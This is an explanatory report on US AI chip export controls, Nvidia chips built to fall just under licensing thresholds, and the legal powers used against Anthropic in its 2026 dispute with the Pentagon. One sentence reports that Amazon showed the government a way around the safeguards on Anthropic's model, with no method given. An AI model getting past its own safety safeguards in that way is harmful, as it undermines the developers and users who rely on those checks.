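# Export controls, the rivalry in AI computing power, and state pressure on domestic AI developers

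## What are AI chip export controls, and why does computing power matter?

AI chip export controls are legal limits on sending foreign countries or foreign persons the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has built up an extensive set of these controls since October 2022, aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses licences. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

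These controls apply first to American companies, because the seller must usually ask permission. They therefore give the US government power over its own technology industry as well as over its rival. In 2026 it used export-control law against one of the country's leading AI developers and bargained with the country's largest chipmaker over sales to China. China's government also steers its own firms' chip purchases, deals and staff. Whether a country gains by pressing its own developers in this way depends partly on how much computing power matters and how far export licensing can restrict access to it.

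### Training, running and the supply of chips

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. In training, a developer feeds a model text and other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task.

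By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or about 10¹² operations per token. It would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

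Training a model and running it also place different demands on the hardware. Training uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters a great deal. Running a model splits into separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle, and memory speed is often the limit. A country short of computing power may train weaker models, or train good ones and then struggle to run them for many users and automated agents.

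Chips are easier to stop at a border than data, algorithms and skilled people, which also matter, because chips are physical, expensive and countable, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips in AI data centres, and much AI software depends on its programming tools. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most advanced AI chips, both for Nvidia and for its competitors. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The high-bandwidth memory beside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each of these firms can act as a chokepoint, because a buyer it refuses cannot quickly find or build a replacement at any price.

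Much of that chain lies outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began the present regime, added two new versions of this rule, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. It also restricted equipment that Chinese factories could use to make such chips themselves.

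Chip controls can plausibly slow a rival or make the same result more expensive, but they are not a permanent barrier. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed stock of chips can achieve more each year.

### How a licence works

Suppose an American exporter wants to ship a thousand data-centre chips to a cloud company in Singapore whose parent company is in Beijing.

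An exporter first checks whether its item is on the Commerce Control List. ECRA authorises the Commerce Department to keep this list and to require licences for the items on it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from GAO, Congress's audit office. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the exporter uses a chip's specifications to determine whether it belongs there.

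The exporter next checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Singapore is not in that group, but the exporter must also check the end user. Under guidance that BIS issued in May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a supplier needs a licence to supply a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company takes delivery in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that face extra requirements, and it restricts some uses, especially military ones.

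So this sale needs a licence unless one of the exceptions in the regulations covers it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies judge the application against a review policy that BIS has published in advance, and the choice of policy strongly affects the outcome. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular chip, buyer and safeguards without presuming either answer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. The Singapore company would therefore have a worse chance of getting a licence than its parent in Beijing.

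The obligation also continues after the chip is exported. Sending it from Singapore to a third country (a reexport), or transferring it to another company in Singapore, can require a new licence.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts this release as an export. The law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

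BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a specified transaction even if the published rules do not. The US government sent one to Nvidia in August 2022, weeks before it published any general rule on AI chips. In June 2026, an export-control letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, caused two of the company's models to go offline.

### Thresholds, and a chip built to fit beneath them

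BIS justified the October 2022 rule by citing China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and its surveillance of its own citizens. China's government deliberately joins civilian and military research, which BIS argued made it harder to tell which items would end up in restricted uses. The chip controls therefore covered military and civilian buyers across the whole country, under a general presumption of denial. BIS excluded deemed exports from the new chip requirement, so showing chip technology to a Chinese engineer in California did not trigger it.

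A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also met a threshold for processing power. That threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers met the processing threshold, since 300 × 16 = 4,800.

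Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion such operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing speed unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in October 2023, writing that it had learned that chips outside the first rule could offer nearly comparable capability for training AI models (BIS, 2023). It dropped the link speed test and kept the product of processing speed and bit length, renamed "total processing performance". It also added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have assembled a restricted amount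 of compute from many small unrestricted chips.

The new rule had two tiers for data-centre chips. The upper tier covered chips with a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered chips with a density below 5.92 that either scored at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could send lower-tier chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and the agencies raised no objection within 25 days.

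Nvidia then produced the H20, which Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as specially designed to meet the American limits. The H20 scores 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence | Licence |
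| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has less than half the A100's score, so on this measure the threshold worked. But BIS had set the threshold with training in mind, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory, which makes it much better at running models than its score suggests. The US government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

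The 2023 revision closed a second gap. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad, so BIS extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever it operated. BIS also added countries to the list of destinations that required a licence, with a presumption of approval for most of them. Renting computing power remotely remained largely unrestricted. BIS asked cloud companies for comments on the practice in 2023 and adopted a rule on it in November 2026.

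### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip export controls from China and a list of risky destinations to almost every country. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) divides countries into three groups. Close allies and partners, of which the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counts 18, could receive chips without a licence. BIS would still presume denial for arms-embargoed countries. Every other country got an allocation, and BIS would presume approval until the country's total reached that figure and refuse applications afterwards, except for small orders and separately approved data centres. American cloud companies that wanted a single approval to build worldwide would have had to keep at least half of their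 controlled chips in the United States, and could have placed no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

The rule also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first-ever export controls on model weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so controls on chips alone would not stop a model trained on those chips from being sent abroad. BIS applied the controls to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Ten thousand A100s running nonstop at full 16-bit speed would need about a year to perform that many. BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

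Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

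The press release did not repeal the rule, however, and GAO found in May 2026 that it was still legally in effect, a year after officials had stopped applying it. Exporters were unsure how much of the older law the pause had suspended, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to restate the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies that same month. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule in November 2026. The United States had never enforced its export control on model weights in the 22 months it existed. The new rule deleted that control-list entry, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

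### Two aims that pull apart

Officials of both administrations have given the same pair of aims. They want to deny computing power to a rival, and they want the rest of the world to build on American technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Diffusion Rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI globally. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee who cancelled it, promised to share the technology with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) joins both aims in one sentence. (Its title reflects an executive order under which BIS now writes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".)

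These aims conflict in every sale to China. When Nvidia is barred from selling a chip there, the customer can buy from Huawei, whose Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative, and the customer's engineers then write their software for Huawei's hardware. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage American firms, but it tightened the controls in the same document.

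Which side is right depends mostly on whether Chinese factories can supply enough good substitutes. If they can't, blocking chip sales reduces both Nvidia's revenue and China's computing power, which is the tradeoff BIS intends. Otherwise, the United States gives up a market and gets little in return. The case for chip controls therefore depends heavily on the controls on chipmaking equipment, which keep substitutes scarce.

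Outside China, the difficulty is diversion, in which chips sent to a friendly country go on to a Chinese buyer. The surest way to prevent this is to limit how many chips the friendly country receives. The Diffusion Rule did so with national allocations, but that meant telling potential customers they could have only a limited amount of American technology. The Trump administration thought this drawback too great and dropped the allocations. The same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. It was trying to use guidance both to prevent diversion and to keep foreign customers for American technology, but this left BIS without a ceiling on how many chips could reach the countries through which diversion runs.

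## What powers can the US government use against its own AI companies?

Export licensing is one of several powers that American officials can use on an AI developer at home. Officials must clear different hurdles before using each one, and a company's chance of a hearing varies just as much. The powers also bear on different parts of the business. Developer independence is a company's ability to decide six things for itself:

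- **Permitted uses:** what customers may do with its models.
- **Release dates:** when a model goes on offer, and when it comes off.
- **Customers:** whom the company sells to, at home and abroad.
- **Computing suppliers:** whose chips and data centres it uses.
- **Staffing:** whom it hires, and who may work on which model.
- **Public statements:** what it tells the world about its models, its policies and the government.

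Ordinary privacy, safety and employment law limits every company in each of these areas, but officials can use most of the powers below against a single named company.

### Contract terms and the choice of supplier

The government is a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys without making any finding about the seller. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A developer that accepts this language gives up its say over how the Pentagon may use its products. The language conflicted with Anthropic's existing contract, which barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The law professor Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits.

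A company can refuse such terms and lose the sale, but refusing is harder when competitors accept. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office or in court, but agencies have wide latitude to define what they need.

### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

Two statutes allow the government to designate a company a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that the supplier endangers national security. This goes further than declining to buy from the company, because it bars the company from some or all government work, including work under other companies' contracts.

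The military's version is section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Only the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use it, and only when there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. The section doesn't define "adversary". National security systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and military command, but not routine office software.

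Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and find in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also send Congress a summary of the risk assessment. The company has no right under this section to advance notice or a chance to reply. It loses the right to bring a bid protest at GAO or in federal court only if the secretary withholds the reasons on national-security grounds.

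These requirements used to be stricter. Until December 2024, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Congress replaced this with the duty to consult. It also removed a rule against delegating the decision to officials below each service's top acquisition executive.

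Section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code is broader and gives the company more procedural protection. The head of any executive agency can use it, and the risk can come from "any person", so officials don't have to identify an adversary. It covers information technology, including "cloud computing services of all types", which would include a model that a civilian agency uses over a network.

The agency's acquisition and information chiefs must first jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the company, which has 30 days to contest it. The agency head must also make the same written findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. In an urgent case, the head can act first and hear the company afterwards. The power expires in December 2033.

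A company can challenge a section 4713 action only in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, and only within 60 days. Under section 1327 of the U.S. Code, the judges must strike down an action if it is arbitrary, is unconstitutional, exceeds the government's statutory authority, violates required procedures or lacks enough support in the record. The company can see the parts of that record that are neither classified nor privileged. Only the judges see classified material, so the company may have to respond to evidence it can't read.

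Both statutes concern government purchasing. An agency can exclude a company from a procurement or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor on a particular contract. Neither statute lets an official forbid a bank or hospital from buying the company's models. An analysis in Lawfare argued that the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic went beyond what the statute authorises.

### The Defense Production Act

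Unlike the supply-chain statutes, which push companies out of government work, the Defense Production Act (DPA) can force a company to do it. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its main powers, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, apply whenever the president deems their use "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

A priority order, also called a rated order, would require an AI developer to serve the government before its other customers. The president can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept such an order. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules sets two levels of priority, DO and the higher DX. Agencies already use rated orders regularly, including for software and IT services.

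The allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Data centres are facilities and cloud computing is a service, so on a plain reading a president could divide scarce computing power among developers. Nobody knows whether courts would accept that, because the power has rarely been used since the 1950s.

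The act limits the president's powers. It excludes contracts of employment, so he can't use priority orders to conscript a company's researchers. He also can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless it is scarce and essential to defence, and meeting defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship in that market. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but left this limit worded in terms of "material", so it is unclear how much the limit protects a company selling access to a model.

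The act also lets the president demand information. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, once officials have defined the inquiry and established that no other agency holds adequate data. Companies can ask for confidentiality. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Such reporting leaves decisions to the company, but officials can use the reports to judge where a later order might be worth issuing.

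Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved the date from 30 September, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, but it let the powers lapse in 1990–91 and again in autumn 2025.

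A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) to 2031. The bill would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This would restrict the president on paper, but he decides when to declare a national emergency. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that President Trump pointed to the DPA in September as one of the existing laws that could rein in AI, while experts warned that such tools had never been tested on frontier models.

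### Could the act force a company to change its model?

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). These threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain designation implies that the technology is too risky to buy, while a DPA order implies that it is essential.

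Whether such an order would be lawful depends on what the government demands. If it wants only faster access to the product everyone else buys, its authority is well established.

A demand for Claude without the contractual limits on its use is harder to judge. The government could argue that this would change only the terms of sale, not the model or its weights, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

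Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But both grounds apply only "unless Commerce directs otherwise", so the executive branch can remove them. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, which seems right on the text alone.

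The government's case under the Defense Production Act is weakest if it demands that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, notes that some agencies have read the act as covering goods a company doesn't ordinarily make, but he objects that Congress should have stated so large a power clearly, and didn't. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports his objection, since it makes judges sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

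The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and gives no power of its own to compel production. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The Defense Production Act does give a power to compel production, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

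Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, an order to change them would compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some algorithmic curation of content, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Lower courts would have little guidance on model training.

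Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Because few companies would want to risk prosecution, the threat of an order can work even if the order itself would be unlawful. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat to Anthropic probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. This is a strong claim about an order the government never issued, but it is easier to defend if regulation includes pressure as well as formal orders. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the DPA against American companies would destroy the act's bipartisan support and weaken the country against China (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

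### Export licensing

An "is informed" letter works faster than any of these. BIS can send one confidentially, without any public process, and the licence requirement takes effect at once. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026 and, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), pulled two models worldwide within hours. BIS cited a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawyers dispute whether using a model over a network counts as an export at all.

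A company has unusually little room to contest such a letter. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, and it lets anyone harmed by a final decision ask a court to set that decision aside as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts ECRA functions from nearly all of the Act's provisions, including the chapter on judicial review, with exceptions for some penalty proceedings.

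Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or acted outside its statute. A company therefore has to argue that BIS had no power to issue the letter, not just that the letter was unreasonable. A lawsuit of 23 June 2026 against the Anthropic order took this approach.

Export controls most obviously affect foreign customers, but the deemed-export rule can also apply them to a company's own employees. If BIS controls a model's weights, employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents may need a licence to work with them. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers who would fix the problem the government is worried about, and make foreign talent harder to recruit.

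### Emergency powers, tariffs and equity stakes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury Department's sanctions are based mostly on this statute. It reaches further than export licensing in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services and apply whether or not a service counts as an export.

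However, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. Export law has no such exception. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, models and their outputs are arguably informational materials too. If courts agreed, IEEPA would be of little use for cutting off foreign access to a chatbot. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

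The Trump administration also used IEEPA for tariffs, until the Supreme Court struck down the core of them. Other trade statutes still allow tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security, which usually takes months. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a tariff on imported chips raises the cost of computing power for American developers. Officials can then exempt one company as a favour and refuse another.

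The government can also buy into a company. In July 2025 the rare-earths miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, putting the Pentagon in line to become its largest shareholder. The Pentagon used the DPA's financing powers, which don't explicitly mention equity. The House bill would keep any such stake below 15% and allow one only where private investors won't supply the money on reasonable terms. A company has to agree to sell, so the purchase is formally a voluntary deal. Once the government holds shares, it can use its influence as an owner to affect any of the six parts of the company's independence.

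### Informal requests and pressure through suppliers

Officials often start by asking. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in one of its models or withdraw it, and sent the export letter only after the company refused. Officials can make a request without meeting any legal condition, and it may leave no written record. The request carries weight because the official may have a formal power to use if the company refuses.

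Courts offer some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. Coercion is hard to prove, especially when a company complies after a phone call and then keeps quiet about it.

Pressure can also arrive through another company. A frontier developer typically rents much of its computing power from cloud companies that it can't quickly replace. The largest cloud companies are government contractors. They also resell developers' models to agencies, and they need BIS licences to send restricted chips to many of their data centres abroad. Officials therefore have several ways to reach a developer without sending it anything:

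1. Under either supply-chain statute, an agency can direct a cloud contractor to exclude the developer from a subcontract. The developer then loses the government customers it was reaching through that contractor.
2. Under the DPA, the president can put the government's computing orders ahead of everyone else's, which leaves the developer waiting for capacity.
3. An official can let the cloud company know that its own contracts or licences may suffer if it keeps helping the developer.

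The supply-chain statutes don't authorise an agency to make a cloud company stop renting servers to a developer for ordinary commercial work. But a cloud company with billions of dollars in government business may go further than the law requires and become less willing to help the developer. The developer would then have no order to challenge.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It was also reportedly the partner that showed the government a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model, which led to the request and then the letter. Nothing suggests that officials pressed Amazon to do so. Still, a developer whose computing supplier also works for the government has to expect that the supplier and the government may share what they learn.

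### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Whom it reaches | Speed | Hearing and court review | Independence most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A government purchase | Bidders and contractors | Next contract or renewal | Bid protest | Permitted uses |
| Section 3252 | Risk from an adversary to a national security system | Military suppliers and subcontractors | Days | No advance hearing; withholding the reasons blocks bid protests | Customers |
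| Section 4713 | Risk from any person to government IT | Suppliers and subcontractors of any agency | 30 days or more; faster if urgent | 30 days to reply; D.C. appeals court | Customers |
| DPA orders | President deems them necessary for defence | Any company able to perform | Days | No advance hearing; federal court | Permitted uses, customers, computing suppliers |
| DPA information demands | Need for data to administer the act | Any person or company | Days to weeks | Right to counsel; a court enforces subpoenas | None directly |
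| Export-control letter | BIS judgement of a security risk | Exporters and their foreign staff | Hours | No ordinary review; claims that BIS lacked power remain | Customers, release dates, staffing |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Dealings with a foreign interest | Days | Federal court; exception for informational materials | Customers |
| Section 232 tariffs | Finding that imports threaten security | Importers | Months | Limited court review | Computing suppliers |
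| Equity stake | Company agrees to sell | The company itself | Weeks to months | Mostly oversight by Congress | Potentially all six |
| Informal request | None | Anyone | Hours | Only if the company can prove coercion | Potentially all six |

None of these statutes gives officials a general power to approve a model before its release to Americans. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it responded to a control on foreigners by withdrawing its models from American users as well. A developer that could verify its users' nationality would be less likely to have to do this.

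None of these powers lets officials dictate what a company says in public either. But officials could retaliate against a developer that criticises the government by using a power meant for something else, such as a designation or a licence requirement. The First Amendment forbids such retaliation, but the company has to show that its speech was the reason, which is harder when the law lets officials keep their reasons secret.

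## Can the Pentagon blacklist an American AI developer?

The courts are split. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both statutes that allow it, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and two broader orders against the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't stop those contractors from dealing with the company on other work.

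### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

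Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision, and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that Congress never considered when it wrote the existing laws. He negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March, and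 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay that called for hard limits on how democratic governments use AI. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

When Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February and threatened a designation or a Defense Production Act order if Anthropic did not comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

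### The orders to agencies and contractors

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

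Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the State Department soon followed.

The formal findings came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday, and Anthropic received notice on Wednesday. On Wednesday morning, Michael also emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". On Thursday, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

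### What rival developers agreed to

According to press reports, Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to lift their usual restrictions for the Pentagon's unclassified work. In February, xAI reportedly also accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, the company added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans.

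Amodei attacked the deal in an internal memo that soon leaked, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. The substantive disagreement was over uses that the law permits but the developer considers dangerous. A limit that refers to current law does little for a developer that thinks the law is out of date. Anthropic wanted its two limits to apply even to legal uses.

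### Could the order have cut off Anthropic's computing power?

Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. All three cloud companies hold large Pentagon contracts. Renting servers or selling chips to Anthropic is "commercial activity", so Hegseth's order, read literally, required those companies to choose between Anthropic and the military. Nvidia was at risk too, because the order covered any "supplier" or "partner" of the military.

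Losing government customers would have reduced Anthropic's revenue, but without its cloud suppliers, it couldn't have trained new models or run Claude for anyone.

The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported this part of the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Lin noted that Hegseth could have enforced it quietly by denying future contracts to companies that disobeyed. The cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon didn't give in, and told customers in early March that Claude would remain available for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

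Other companies were more nervous. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

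The Pentagon enforced the narrower exclusion. It began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. What happened to Anthropic's own contracts is less clear. The appeals judges wrote in April that the Pentagon had terminated them, but government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

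### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252, the military's own supply-chain statute. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin's free-speech ruling depended on the officials' motive. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government can win only by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post.

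The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared it for sensitive work. She also found that no one at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

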